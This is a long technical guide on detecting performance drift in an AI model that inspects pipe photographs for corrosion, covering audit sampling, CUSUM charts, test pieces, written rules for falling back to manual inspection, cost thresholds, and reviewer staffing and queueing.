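The results of the engineers' visits are more informative. Engineers confirm 95 corroded sections per week before the drift and 80 per week afterwards. The weekly count has a standard deviation of about 10, so a single week at 80 would not be unusual, but a four-week total of 320 instead of 380 would be hard to explain by chance. The count would also fall if the plant had less corrosion, perhaps because of recent repairs. Someone has to check what the model passed to tell whether the model has declined or there is less corrosion to find.

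### Auditing what the model passed

An audit sample is a random selection of the items that the model passed, which a person then inspects. It measures misses directly and works whether the photographs, the pipes or the standard has changed. The difficulty is that misses are rare. At the example site they rise from 5 to 20 among 9,500 passed photographs, or from 0.05% to 0.21%. If p is the share of misses, the probability of finding at least one in a sample of n photographs is

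1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Photographs audited in a week | Chance of finding a miss, healthy model | Chance of finding a miss, drifted model |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15% | 47% |
| 1,420 | 53% | 95% |

An audit of 300 photographs finds no misses in more than half of the weeks after the decline. An audit of 1,420 almost always finds at least one miss after the decline, but it also does so in about half of the weeks when the model is healthy, so a single miss doesn't prove that the model has declined.

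An audit that finds no misses is not strong evidence that the model is sound either. If n photographs contain no misses, the true share of misses could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 300 photographs that is 1%, or 95 of the 9,500 pipes. If the model found 80 corroded sections and missed 95, its recall would be below 50%.

These figures assume that the auditor is always right. If auditors recognise only 80% of the corroded sections in their sample, the chance of finding a miss after the decline falls from 47% to 40%. False alarms are a bigger problem. An auditor who wrongly sees corrosion in 1% of sound sections will report three false alarms in every 300 photographs, compared with an average of 0.6 real misses by the drifted model. Somebody therefore has to check each suspected miss at the pipe.

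Even then, inspectors may disagree. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Understanding Current Damage and Scoring Priority* (Yasuno, 2026) describes considerable variation between the damage ratings that different engineers give to Japanese bridges. A second opinion on doubtful cases would make the audit more consistent. Auditors also can't use photographs to find corrosion that the camera didn't capture, such as corrosion under insulation, so they should check part of the sample by visiting the pipes.

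A plant is more likely to find misses with the same 300 photographs if it uses stratified sampling, which means dividing the pipes into groups and auditing the riskier ones more heavily. For example, old or recently repainted pipes might appear in a fifth of the passed photographs (1,900) but account for 15 of the drifted model's 20 misses. Auditing 240 photographs from this group and 60 from the rest would then raise the chance of finding at least one miss from 47% to 87%. The chance would also rise for a healthy model, from 15% to 42% if four of its five misses were in the high-risk group, which the plant has to allow for when it decides how many misses should cause a warning.

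The sample no longer represents all passed photographs equally, so staff must weight the results. Each miss found in the high-risk group represents about 8 misses in the plant (1,900 / 240), and each miss found elsewhere represents about 127 (7,600 / 60). The 60 photographs give a very rough estimate, but without them the audit could not detect a decline on pipes that nobody considered risky.

### Adding up the evidence over weeks

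Since one week's audit is weak evidence, a plant should combine the results of several. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the misses above a normal level:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of misses in this week's audit, and k is an allowance set between the average for a healthy model and the average for a drifted one. The total S starts at 0 and can't go below it. When S reaches a limit h, the chart gives a warning.

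With 300 photographs a week, the example site's audit finds an average of 0.16 misses a week before the drift and 0.63 after it. A reasonable choice is k = 1/3 and h = 2. The table shows a possible run of weeks after the decline.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses found (x) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Running total (S) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.00 |

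No week had more than one miss, but the total still reaches the limit in week 7. This run is close to the average, as the next table shows. The table assumes that auditors make no mistakes and that there are exactly 5 or 20 misses a week among the passed photographs.

| Weekly audit and rule at the example site | Average time between false warnings | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 300 photographs, warning at any miss | 7 weeks | 2 weeks |
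| 300 photographs, CUSUM with k = 1/3, h = 2 | 116 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 1,000 photographs, CUSUM with k = 1, h = 3 | 243 weeks | 3 weeks |

The chart reduces false warnings from one every seven weeks to one in more than two years, but it takes longer to detect a real decline. In seven weeks, the drifted model passes about 100 more corroded sections than it would have before the drift, and the six weeks of retraining have not yet begun. Auditing 1,000 photographs a week cuts the detection delay by more than half. A plant that cannot audit that many can shorten the delay by lowering h and accepting more false warnings.

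Because the total resets at 0, a CUSUM chart that stands at 0 reacts to new misses in the same way after one good month as after five good years. This is an advantage over methods that give full weight to a long healthy past. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that tracks a model's average loss since monitoring began and limits the probability of a false warning. At the example site, however, six bad weeks after 50 good ones would raise the average only from 5 to 6.6 misses a week. According to *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), its method for monitoring without a fixed end date may react too slowly to a change that follows a long stable period, and is also insensitive in its first weeks.

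### Testing the model on known defects

A plant can test the model on known defects instead of searching for rare misses. Suppose the example site has 50 known corroded sections. The healthy model misses 2.5 of them on average, and the drifted model misses 10. If the plant treats six or more misses as a warning, the test detects the decline 95% of the time and gives a false warning 4% of the time. An audit needs 1,420 photographs for the same chance of detection, and its chance of finding a miss when the model is healthy is far higher than 4%.

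This only works if the 50 sections show current conditions at the plant. Stored pictures don't, and because neither they nor the model changes, the model's recall on them will stay at 95% every week even as its recall on the plant's pipes falls to 80%. Stored pictures are still worth running because they can reveal a faulty software update or a wrong setting.

To detect drift, staff have to photograph real test pieces with the same camera, under the same light and on the same route as everything else. A bottle factory can put marked defective bottles on the line. A chemical plant can mount pieces of corroded pipe, taken from earlier repairs, along the drone's route. If painters coat the lines blue, they have to coat some of the test pieces too, or the test will miss the very change that matters. Fifty pictures of five pieces are also weaker evidence than pictures of 50 pieces, since the model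 will tend to make the same mistake on the same piece each time. (Hiding known defects among the photographs that people review serves a different purpose, which is to test the people.)

Test pieces cover only the defects that plant staff have thought of. In Abbassi and colleagues' study, a set of older defects would not have exposed the bottle model's failure on open marks. The pieces are also no longer a useful test if their pictures end up in the training data, because the model can then recognise them even if it is poor at finding corrosion elsewhere.

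Before release, engineers can test on altered pictures which statistics are worth monitoring. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review, describes Augur, a framework in which developers introduce controlled drift and record which statistics change along with the model's performance. The review concludes that no single statistic suits every use. For the pipe photographs, engineers could darken, blur or recolour labelled pictures and see whether brightness, scores or embeddings best track the loss of recall. They should repeat the comparison once real drift has occurred, because simulated and real changes differed considerably in *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*.

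### Using several signals together

*FMMO* (2026), a monitoring framework for models whose true answers arrive late or never, assumes that no single signal is adequate, so it gives a warning if any one of its methods indicates a decline. This makes a missed decline less likely but false warnings more frequent. If four independent monitors each give a false warning in 5% of weeks, at least one will do so in 19% of weeks.

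The example site can limit this by using the signals for different purposes. Comparisons of photographs and scores are fast and cheap, so staff can use them to decide where to look, for example on the lines that one drone covers. Audits and test pieces are slower and cost more, but they measure misses, so the plant should use them to decide whether the model has declined. The switching rule determines what the plant does after a warning. The random audit has to continue even in weeks without a warning, because a stricter corrosion standard doesn't change the photographs or the scores.

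## Writing the switching rule

A plant should write its switching rule while the model is still performing well. The rule sets out what triggers the fallback, who orders it, how much inspection becomes manual and when the fallback ends. Without a rule, a supervisor has to decide all this after a warning, when the cost of extra inspectors is easier to see than the missed defects they would prevent.

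### The safety cage

The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, the standards body of Europe's space agencies and industry, recommends a similar safeguard for space systems, called a safety cage. This is conventional software or hardware that blocks or replaces a model's output before it can cause harm.

Engineers first list how the model could fail and what each failure would do to the spacecraft. For each serious failure, they set a limit, such as a maximum temperature, within which the spacecraft can still avoid a catastrophe. They then write rules that pair a condition the software can check with an intervention. An intervention either prevents a change, for example by refusing a command, or forces one, for example by switching to a back-up.

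In one of the handbook's examples, a model estimates a lander's distance from the surface of the Moon to time the firing of its engines. The lander wastes fuel if it fires them too early and crashes if it fires them too late. A conventional algorithm therefore estimates the same distance in parallel, though less precisely. The software compares the two estimates, checks whether the incoming data resemble the training data, and selects which estimate to use. It can give the conventional algorithm more weight near the surface.

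The ECSS handbook advises engineers, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". A second learned model could fail for the same reason as the first. The handbook also warns that a system can pass through unsafe states while it switches to a back-up. At the example site, this would happen if staff switched the model off on Monday and reviewers started on Thursday, because nobody would judge the photographs in between. The plant should leave even a poor model running until the reviewers start work.

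A plant monitors the model with audits and test pieces, and uses people as the back-up. This arrangement reacts much more slowly than a safety cage. The lander has a second estimate at every moment, whereas a plant has no second judgment of most photographs and may need weeks to notice a decline.

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, list what engineers must show before an AI system may control machinery with older control logic as its back-up. Their paper leaves out human-AI interaction, but the same conditions make sense for a plant whose back-up is its inspectors:

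- The monitoring detects the decline and hands over the work before the situation becomes unsafe.
- The inspectors can keep the plant safe once they take over.
- Neither the model nor the monitoring can cause the inspectors to fail.

Inspectors may get worse at manual inspection while the model does it for them, in which case relying on the model has weakened its back-up. Old control logic doesn't have this problem, because it works as well after five years unused as it did on its first day.

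### The parts of a rule

The trigger should be something staff can observe, such as six or more misses on the 50 test pieces, rather than "inadequate performance". Choosing the number is difficult. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that the infrastructure for alerts was easy to build but no one knew how to set the thresholds. For full manual inspection, the number can be calculated from the cost condition below.

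Some triggers need no statistics, because the plant knows in advance when painters will start on a line, when a new camera will arrive and when a stricter corrosion standard will take effect. If the rule starts a partial fallback on the day of the change, the plant avoids the detection delay, which averages seven weeks when it audits 300 photographs a week.

The rule also needs to set a maximum time that the plant may rely on a model it knows or suspects has degraded. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (Institution of Engineering and Technology, 2024) asks designers to define limits for handing control to a person, so that the person still has time to understand the situation and make the system safe.

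A plant can work out this time from the number of extra misses it will accept. If the example site accepts 30 from any one decline, it has two weeks, because the drifted model causes 15 a week. With the seven-week audit, the site would exceed this limit before the first warning. The test pieces have a 95% chance of detecting the decline in a single week, so they would leave about a week to organise the fallback. The rule should also state what happens when the time runs out. If the next step starts automatically, a warning that nobody has investigated can't stay open for months.

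The extent of the fallback is the set of lines, drones or types of pipe that people take over. A blurred lens on one drone doesn't justify reading the pictures from all the others.

On every shift, someone should be able to order the fallback without further approval. A needless week of full manual inspection costs the example site about 19,900 euros, while waiting a week for an absent manager leads to 15 extra misses. Six of the engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed worked with on-call rotas, in which one engineer at a time was responsible for a model, usually for a week or two. At a plant, the shift supervisor could have this role. Ending the fallback is less urgent, so the rule can require two signatures for it.

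The rule must also cover items that the model has already passed, since the decline began before the warning. If detection took seven weeks, the example site has 66,500 passed photographs from that period, with about 140 missed sections among them. At a minute each, reading them all would take about 1,100 hours. The high-risk group from the stratified audit contains 13,300 of these photographs and about 105 of the misses, so staff should start with that group, which would take about 220 hours. They need to go back only to the last date the model passed a meaningful test, which is another reason to run the test pieces every week. A bottle factory would have to hold its stock and perhaps trace bottles it has already delivered.

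This only works if the plant keeps the photographs and the model's scores. ECSS recommends logging a model's inputs and outputs whenever the safety cage flags an output as invalid. A plant has to log every input and output, because staff learn only later which outputs were wrong.

Finally, the rule should base the return to AI inspection on test results. If it sets a date instead, the plant may put a poor replacement model into service because the six weeks are over.

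### Steps of fallback

A plant can choose a step that matches the cause of the decline, and it doesn't have to go through them in order.

| Step | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lower flagging threshold | The model is unsure about the defects it misses | Fails on defects that the model confidently passes |
| Model used only where it still works | The plant knows which pipes or pictures have changed | The remaining pipes may also have changed |
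| Earlier or simpler model | A new release is faulty | An earlier model usually has the same trouble with drift |
| Manual inspection of high-risk items | Most misses fall in a known group | Leaves misses in the other groups |
| Full manual inspection | The decline is general or nobody knows its cause | Needs many reviewers, who also miss defects |
| Reduced load or shutdown | People can't judge the pipes in time | Interrupts production |

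Lowering the flagging threshold is the quickest step. Suppose the model flags photographs that score above 0.5, and haze has lowered the scores of some corroded sections to between 0.3 and 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3, the model flags those sections again. If the number of flagged photographs rises from 500 to 1,500 a week, an engineer who spends a minute on each needs about 17 more hours a week to check them.

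The step fails when the model is confidently wrong about a new kind of defect. The score reflects how closely a photograph resembles the corroded pipes in the training data, and a new defect may look more like the sound ones. If corrosion under a new blue coating scores 0.02, as thousands of sound sections do, the threshold would have to fall below 0.02 to catch it. The model would then flag most of the plant, which would amount to a full manual inspection. In Abbassi and colleagues' bottle plant, the model was confidently wrong on almost a third of all images after the drift.

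Auditors can tell which case applies from the scores of the misses they have found. Scores just under the threshold suggest that lowering it will help. If the misses score no higher than sound pipes, the plant needs a different step. Since an audit finds few misses, staff should also include the scores of test pieces that the model missed.

Restricting the model to conditions where it still works saves more labour than replacing it everywhere. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of this with 240 online workers acting as comment moderators. The workers chose keywords for which they trusted a model, and the model acted only on comments containing them. When the model had been trained on comments from the same community, the combination did better than either the model or the keywords alone. When it had been trained on other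 data, the combination improved precision but still did worse than the keywords alone.

A drifted inspection model is more like the one trained on other data, so the result is a warning. The study also measured precision and the number of comments covered because moderators can tolerate missed comments, but a plant can't tolerate missed corrosion. The workers had to use examples to judge where the model was reliable, while the plant has an advantage because its maintenance records show which lines the painters have reached. The plant should keep auditing the lines where it still uses the model, in case something other than the paint has changed.

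Software companies often fall back on another model. Six of the 18 engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues described replacing a faulty model with a simpler, older or retrained one. One advertising company switched to a second model only if that model was performing within a set range. An engineer working on recommender systems accepted a less profitable model to keep the service running.

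An older model is little help against drift, so a plant is safer with a back-up that does not depend on photographs. The example site could go back to a fixed schedule, with engineers visiting each pipe according to its age, contents and last visit date. This would be less selective than a model that is working well, but new paint or a blurred lens would not affect it. As at the advertising company, staff should test the back-up before they need it.

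Manually inspecting high-risk items can catch many of the model's misses for the labour involved. At the example site, reviewing the 1,900 high-risk photographs that the model passed takes about 32 hours a week. If reviewers find 85% of the 15 misses in that group, they will catch 12 or 13. They may find fewer if the photographs that the model gets wrong are also hard for people. The five misses outside the high-risk group would remain, so this step doesn't suit a plant where a single leak could kill someone.

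Full manual inspection is appropriate when misses appear across the plant, when nobody can explain them, or when the plant has suspended the model. If the cameras have failed, inspectors must go to the pipes because there are no photographs to read.

A plant should reduce its load or shut down the equipment if people can't judge the pipes in time. Running at a lower pressure or temperature makes some leaks less likely or less harmful and keeps part of the production going. Shutting down and restarting a chemical plant also has risks, so the rule should leave this decision to someone who understands the process.

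### When full manual inspection pays

Full manual inspection is worth its cost if the losses it prevents exceed what the plant spends on it:

N × (rₚ − rₘ) × D × L > S + C × D

N is the number of real defects per week, rₚ is the share that people find, and rₘ is the model's current recall. D is the number of weeks from the switch until the replacement is ready. L is the average loss from a miss, S is the set-up cost, and C is the extra labour cost per week.

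At the example site, people reading every photograph are assumed to find 85% of the 100 corroded sections. The drifted model finds 80%, so switching prevents five misses a week. People must read 9,500 more photographs a week, which costs about 7,900 euros at a minute each and 50 euros an hour. Training the reviewers and setting up their workplaces costs another 12,000 euros.

| Weeks until the replacement | Misses prevented | Total cost in euros | Switching pays if a miss costs more than |
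|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 19,900 | 3,980 euros |
| 6 | 30 | 59,500 | 1,980 euros |
| 12 | 60 | 107,000 | 1,780 euros |

With a longer delay, the set-up cost matters less, but the threshold never falls below about 1,580 euros, which is the cost of a week's labour divided by five misses.

The loss from a miss is the hardest number to estimate. If one missed section in 500 leaks before the next inspection and a leak costs a million euros, the average loss per miss is 2,000 euros, which is just enough to justify switching during a six-week delay. If only one in 1,000 leaks, switching would cost more than it saves. Few plants know their leak rates that precisely, so the calculation is most useful in clear cases. Where a leak could kill someone, the plant should not base the decision on this calculation alone.

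The labour figure covers only the reading. If reviewers also requested visits to 100 more sound sections a week, at 30 euros each, the six-week threshold would rise from 1,980 to about 2,580 euros.

An optimistic delivery date can keep a plant from making a switch that would have saved money. Suppose a miss costs 3,000 euros and the engineers promise every Monday that the new model will be ready in a week. With a one-week delay, switching never looks worthwhile, so the plant waits. If the model arrives after six weeks, the plant has lost 90,000 euros through 30 misses that it could have prevented for 59,500. The rule should use the longest delay that the engineers consider realistic and not restart the calculation each week.

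If people find no more than 80% of the defects, replacing the model is never justified on these grounds, however much a miss costs. Even at 85%, people do worse than the healthy model, which finds 95%, so a plant that handed all inspection to people at the first small decline would miss more defects.

The plant can prevent more misses by continuing to follow up the model's flags while people read every photograph. If people and the model miss sections independently, their combined recall is 1 − 0.2 × 0.15, or 97%, and the plant prevents 17 misses a week instead of five. Switching for a six-week delay then saves money if each miss costs more than about 580 euros. If people find everything the model finds and only five more sections a week, combined recall is 85% and the original calculation still applies. How much the misses overlap probably depends on their cause. Blur makes corrosion hard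 for both people and the model to detect, while a blue coating may affect only the model's recall. Before the first fallback, the site can count on preventing only five misses a week.

To turn the cost condition into a trigger, the plant can solve it for the model's recall:

rₘ < rₚ − (S / D + C) / (N × L)

If a miss costs 5,000 euros and the delay is six weeks, full manual inspection pays once the model's recall falls below 83%.

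### Different limits for leaving and returning

If a plant uses the same limit in both directions, it may go back and forth between the model and people. Suppose the limit is six misses in a weekly test of 50 pieces, and the model's recall has settled at 88%. The model then misses six pieces on average, and six or more in 56% of weeks. If the weekly results are independent, the plant changes over about every second week, even though the model hasn't changed. It starts a fallback around 13 times a year, which at 12,000 euros each time costs more than 150,000 euros.

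Engineers keep a thermostat from switching the heating on and off too often by setting it to turn on at a lower temperature than it turns off. A plant can avoid repeated switching between the model and manual inspection in a similar way, by making the test for returning to the model harder than the test that started the fallback. For instance, the model might have to find at least 93 of 100 corroded sections. A model with 95% recall passes this test 87% of the time, one with 88% recall passes 8% of the time, and one with 80% recall almost never passes. A good replacement model will sometimes fail by chance, and the plant then has to pay for extra days of manual inspection while staff test the model on new pictures.

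### Testing the replacement

Full manual inspection supplies material for the return test. At the example site, reviewers find about 85 corroded sections a week, all photographed under the new conditions. After two weeks, staff have about 170, so they can keep 100 for testing and use the rest for training. They must separate the two groups before retraining starts. The test is somewhat too easy because it contains no corrosion that the reviewers overlooked. Adding the test pieces helps because staff know these are corroded even if a reviewer misses them.

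The replacement must also pass on the old test data. The Institution of Engineering and Technology recommends testing a changed model against the original pass criteria and assessing how the change affects other systems and operators. Staff should fix the criteria before they see the new model's results. One engineer complained to Shankar and colleagues that each person working on a model had a slightly different copy of its evaluation program, which made it unclear when a model was good enough to release.

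Ten of the 18 engineers in that study added failures from live use to their test data. One company queued every failed prediction for three people to review each week, and analysts then collected similar examples. A plant can likewise add the missed defects that triggered each fallback to its test data, so that later models are tested on them.

The replacement model then runs in parallel with the manual inspection. It classifies every new photograph, but its output does not affect which pipes the engineers visit. In a two-week run at the example site, reviewers find about 170 corroded sections, and a replacement with 95% recall should flag about 161 of them. Staff should also check the sections that the model flagged but the reviewers passed, because some will be real defects that the reviewers missed.

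Such a run gives a plant better evidence than it gives many software companies, because a pipe corrodes in the same way whether or not the model flags it. Shankar and colleagues note that a recommender system can't be fully judged this way, because users never react to recommendations they don't see. A two-week run in summer still can't show how well the model will work in snow.

ECSS advises against replacing a model everywhere at once. After the parallel run, engineers can apply the new model to a small share of cases and gradually increase the share if it performs well. They can also keep both versions and send each type of input to the one that handles it better. The example site could start with one drone's photographs while people continue to read those from the other drones. Someone should confirm that the installed version is the one that passed the tests, since the Institution of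 Engineering and Technology warns that staff can load a configuration meant for a different machine.

### Published rules

Few switching rules are public. None of the works cited here gives a complete rule for an inspection model or describes a plant that returned inspection to people while the model awaited retraining. The fallbacks described to Shankar and colleagues were switches from one model to another.

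The closest published rule is for railway track. In December 2025, the US rail safety regulator allowed railroads to replace some visual inspections with automated measurements of track geometry, such as the distance between the rails (Federal Railroad Administration, 2025). The waiver lasts five years, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025). The arrangement is similar, although the equipment takes measurements rather than using a trained model to judge photographs.

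Railroads that measure the track at least monthly may reduce visual inspections from two a week to one. To do so, they must keep defects at or below 2.0 per 100 miles tested, and especially serious defects at or below 0.1 per 100 miles. They must calculate both figures by the Saturday after each measurement. If either is too high, they return to two visual inspections a week, starting the next inspection week, until both figures are within the limits.

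The railroad rule includes several parts of a good switching rule. Its trigger is numerical and has a deadline. The fallback requires no approval and applies to groups of lines the railroad has named in advance. The railroad must also train its inspectors before the programme starts and report any inspections it missed. The industry had asked to reduce visual inspections to two a month, but the regulator kept them weekly, so inspectors keep practising the work they may have to take over.

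The trigger has a serious gap for anyone who wants to copy it, because it measures the condition of the track, not the accuracy of the equipment. If the equipment began to miss defects, the count would fall and the railroad would continue with fewer visual inspections. The Federal Railroad Administration deals with the equipment separately, through technical requirements and a record of whether it was working properly. Railroads must also verify each reported defect on the track, which reveals false alarms but not missed defects. The same limit applies to switching in either direction, although monthly measurements keep a railroad from switching every week.

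IATF 16949, a quality standard for car-parts makers, has a clause on temporary changes to process controls. Advisera's *Alternative controls and control plan* says a company must document its alternative methods, get the customer's approval for them and return to the standard process as soon as possible. A forum post, *I have a problem with 8.5.6.1.1 Temporary change of proces controls*, quotes a further requirement for "restart verification" over a defined period that depends on severity, and asks what that period is supposed to be. A factory that inspects parts with a model could list manual inspection as its alternative and use the results of the parallel run as evidence for the restart.

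Cybersecurity agencies from several countries have published broader advice on using AI in industrial control systems. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* asks owners to include AI in their incident response plans. Inside Telecom's *CISA, Five Eyes Partners Guidance on AI Integration in OT Systems* quotes the agencies as wanting AI systems to "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". Owners still have to turn this advice into triggers and deadlines.

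### A sample rule for the example site

This sample assumes that a miss costs 5,000 euros and that retraining takes six weeks.

| Part of the rule | Example site |
|---|---|
| Weekly checks | Staff run 50 test pieces and audit 300 passed photographs. Results are due by Friday. |
| Trigger for stage 1 | The model misses six or more test pieces, the audit chart reaches its limit, or a planned change takes effect (paint, camera or corrosion standard). |
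| Stage 1: high-risk items | From the next working day, people read all passed photographs of high-risk and changed pipes, about 1,900 a week. The model stays in use. |
| Time limit for stage 1 | Two weeks. Stage 2 then starts unless the quality manager has shown in writing that the warning was false or that the decline affects only the pipes people already check. |
| Trigger for stage 2 | Engineers confirm 11 or more misses from one week of stage 1 reading. |
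| Stage 2: full manual inspection | People read all 10,000 photographs a week. Engineers also check photographs that only the model flagged. |
| Stage 3: reduced load or shutdown | If photographs of a line remain unread after seven days, the plant manager reduces its load, stops it or sends inspectors to the pipes. |
| Authority | The shift supervisor can order stages 1 and 2 without approval. Ending either requires the quality manager and the head of maintenance. |
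| Photographs already passed | Staff reread them back to the last passed test, high-risk pipes first, within two weeks. |
| Longest time in fallback | Eight weeks. The plant manager must then approve a new plan or return to scheduled visits to all pipes. |
| Conditions for return | The replacement finds at least 93 of 100 recent corroded sections and meets the original criteria on old data. It then completes a two-week parallel run and a week on one drone's photographs. |
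| After the return | Staff audit 1,000 photographs a week for four weeks. |

The trigger for stage 2 comes from the recall limit of 83%, which corresponds to 17 misses a week. If three quarters of the misses are in the high-risk group and reviewers find 85% of those, engineers will confirm about 11 a week. After a planned change, the model may still be accurate, so the site can end stage 1 once the test pieces and two weeks of reading show no decline.

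The site should replace the assumed 85% with its own measurement as soon as it can. If its reviewers found only 75%, the site could no longer count on stage 2 to prevent any misses, and it would have to go straight from stage 1 to scheduled visits or a reduced load.

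## Staffing and running the manual review

Stage 2 of the sample rule has people read all 10,000 photographs a week. Suppose a reviewer spends one minute on each photograph, reads for 25 hours a week, and uses the rest of the working week for breaks, doubtful cases and other duties. That reviewer gets through 1,500 photographs a week.

| Work at the example site | Photographs a week | Reviewers needed |
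|---|---|---|
| Model working, people read only its flags | 500 | 0.3 |
| Stage 1, flags and high-risk pipes | 2,400 | 1.6 |
| Stage 2, everything | 10,000 | 6.7 |

Seven reviewers can read 10,500 photographs a week, which leaves little room for absences. If one is ill for a week, the other six leave 1,000 photographs unread, and the team needs two weeks to catch up. Under the rule, staff also have two weeks to reread the photographs the model passed before the warning. If the model's last successful test was a week before the warning, there are 9,500 photographs to reread, which requires about three more reviewers for those two weeks.

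With only two reviewers, the site can handle stage 1 but not stage 2. They read 3,000 photographs a week and leave 7,000 unread, so after six weeks the backlog is 42,000 photographs, including about 420 corroded sections. When the replacement model arrives, the two reviewers still have to review the 500 photographs it flags each week. That leaves time for 2,500 old photographs a week, so clearing the backlog takes about 17 weeks.

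The replacement model can shorten the backlog review if it has passed its tests. It would flag about 2,100 photographs, which the two reviewers could read in less than a week, and it would miss about 21 corroded sections. But it doesn't help during the six weeks themselves, when nobody visits the corroded pipes in the unread photographs.

### Wang and Rachev's queueing model

In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) ask which cases a small team should take over when a model's performance is declining and its replacement is not ready. They had fraud checks, content moderation and radiology in mind, but the problem is the same at a plant.

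In their model, tasks arrive at random, at an average rate λ. The AI system gives each task a risk score s between 0 and 1, indicating how likely its judgment is to be wrong. The system moves at random between a reliable state and one or more degraded states, written θ. In a degraded state, the same score corresponds to a larger expected loss.

Each reviewer in a team of m handles μ tasks per unit of time. When a task arrives, a controller (a supervisor or software) has the task's score, the state of the AI system and the number q of tasks already with the team. The controller can either automate the task, accepting the AI system's judgment, or escalate it to the reviewers.

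Automating costs c_auto(s, θ), the expected loss from an error. Escalating costs a fixed amount c_h for the review, and it also delays later tasks. To price the delay, Wang and Rachev write V(q, θ) for the lowest expected future cost with q tasks in the queue. The controller should escalate if

c_auto(s, θ) ≥ c_h + [V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ)]

The part in square brackets is the cost of adding one task to the queue, called the shadow price of capacity. Suppose a review costs 2 euros and an error on this task would cost 10 euros on average. If adding the task to the queue costs 5 euros, the controller escalates, because the total of 7 euros is less than 10. If the team is so busy that adding it costs 9 euros, the total is 11 euros and the controller automates.

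Since the expected loss rises with the score, the best policy is to escalate every task that scores above a threshold. Wang and Rachev prove that this threshold rises as the queue grows, so a busy team should receive only the riskiest tasks. They also prove, under an extra assumption, that the threshold falls when the AI system degrades, so people should take over more of its work.

### When drift meets a long queue

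These two results conflict during a long decline. Suppose the threshold with an empty queue is 0.5 in the reliable state and 0.3 in the degraded state, and a long queue raises each by 0.4. On the first day of drift, the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.3 and the reviewers receive more work. Once their queue is long, the threshold rises to 0.7. The site then accepts more of the model's judgments than it did before the decline, although the model is now worse.

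Even with the queue held constant, drift has two opposing effects. It raises the expected loss from automating, which favours escalation. But if the decline is likely to last, many more escalations are likely to follow, which raises the value of each place in the queue (its shadow price) and favours holding back. The extra assumption is that drift raises the expected loss, at every score, by at least as much as it raises the shadow price at any queue length, so drift never weakens the overall case for escalation. Wang and Rachev consider this typical of work where a miss does far more harm than a delay.

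The assumption is stricter than it sounds. In the paper's simulation, the expected loss is 50s² in the reliable state and 100s² in the degraded state, so drift adds no expected loss at a score of 0. The assumption therefore holds only if drift doesn't raise the shadow price at all. The simulated threshold still fell during drift, which suggests that the result can hold in cases the proof doesn't cover.

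That simulation covers 10,000 minutes of content moderation, with ten tasks arriving a minute and five reviewers. It compares three policies.

| Policy in Wang and Rachev's simulation | Average total cost | Average queue | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Threshold depends on the queue | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Threshold depends on the queue and drift | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

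The full policy costs 55% less than the fixed threshold, and nearly all of the saving comes from monitoring the queue. Accounting for drift saves a further 3.5%, but it almost halves the severe errors. These figures need some caution because the paper is inconsistent. It gives the team's capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, but five reviewers at 1.2 tasks each can handle only 6. It also attributes massive queues to the fixed threshold, although that policy has the shortest average queue in the table.

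For a plant, the bigger difference is how long the drift lasts. In the simulation, it lasts five minutes on average and returns about 20 minutes after each repair. A queue can absorb five minutes of extra work, but at the example site the extra work continues for six weeks.

### The capacity limit

Wang and Rachev also prove that no threshold can make up for having too few reviewers. For each state, they take the highest threshold that keeps the expected loss from automated tasks within a set tolerance. The tasks above it are the minimum that people must review. If the long-run average of this minimum is below the team's capacity, mμ, a safe policy exists and the queue stays finite. If it is above mμ, either the queue grows without limit or the controller has to automate tasks that push the expected loss past the tolerance. The remaining remedies are to add reviewers or accept fewer tasks.

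A plant shouldn't rely on the long-run average workload. Suppose the example site has one six-week decline a year, during which people must read everything. They must read an average of about 1,600 photographs a week over the year, and two reviewers can read 3,000. The site is stable by the theorem, but some photographs still wait 17 weeks.

It is safer to apply the limit to the decline alone. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives a simple form of it:

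λ × r / (k × μ) < 1

Here r is the share of cases that go to people, k is the number of reviewers and μ is each reviewer's speed. For two reviewers at the example site, 10,000 × r / 3,000 must be below 1, so they can review less than 30% of the photographs.

Even if this condition is met, reviews may come too late. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, treats human review as ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time left to reverse the action. For pipe inspection, this means the expected wait has to be shorter than the time until the pipe leaks.

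A plant that borrows Wang and Rachev's rule should check two of their assumptions. The first is that the AI system's current state is always known, but the example site's audit takes seven weeks on average to reveal a decline. The second is that a higher risk score always means a higher expected loss. If the model is confidently wrong about corrosion under a blue coating, those photographs get low risk scores and are not sent to a human reviewer.

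Wang and Rachev assume that reviewers never make mistakes and that each review costs the same however tired the reviewer is. They leave fatigue for later work. If reviewers find only three quarters of the defects, escalating a photograph removes only three quarters of the expected loss, so fewer escalations are worth their cost.

### How many defects people find

The 85% assumed for the example site is near the top of what researchers have measured. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, puts typical error rates at 20% to 30% for all but very simple inspections, with misses much more common than false alarms. For machined products, *Improving Manufacturing Applications of Machine Learning by Understanding Defect Classification* reports that people find 50% to 80% of defective items, and that reaching the upper end takes considerable training.

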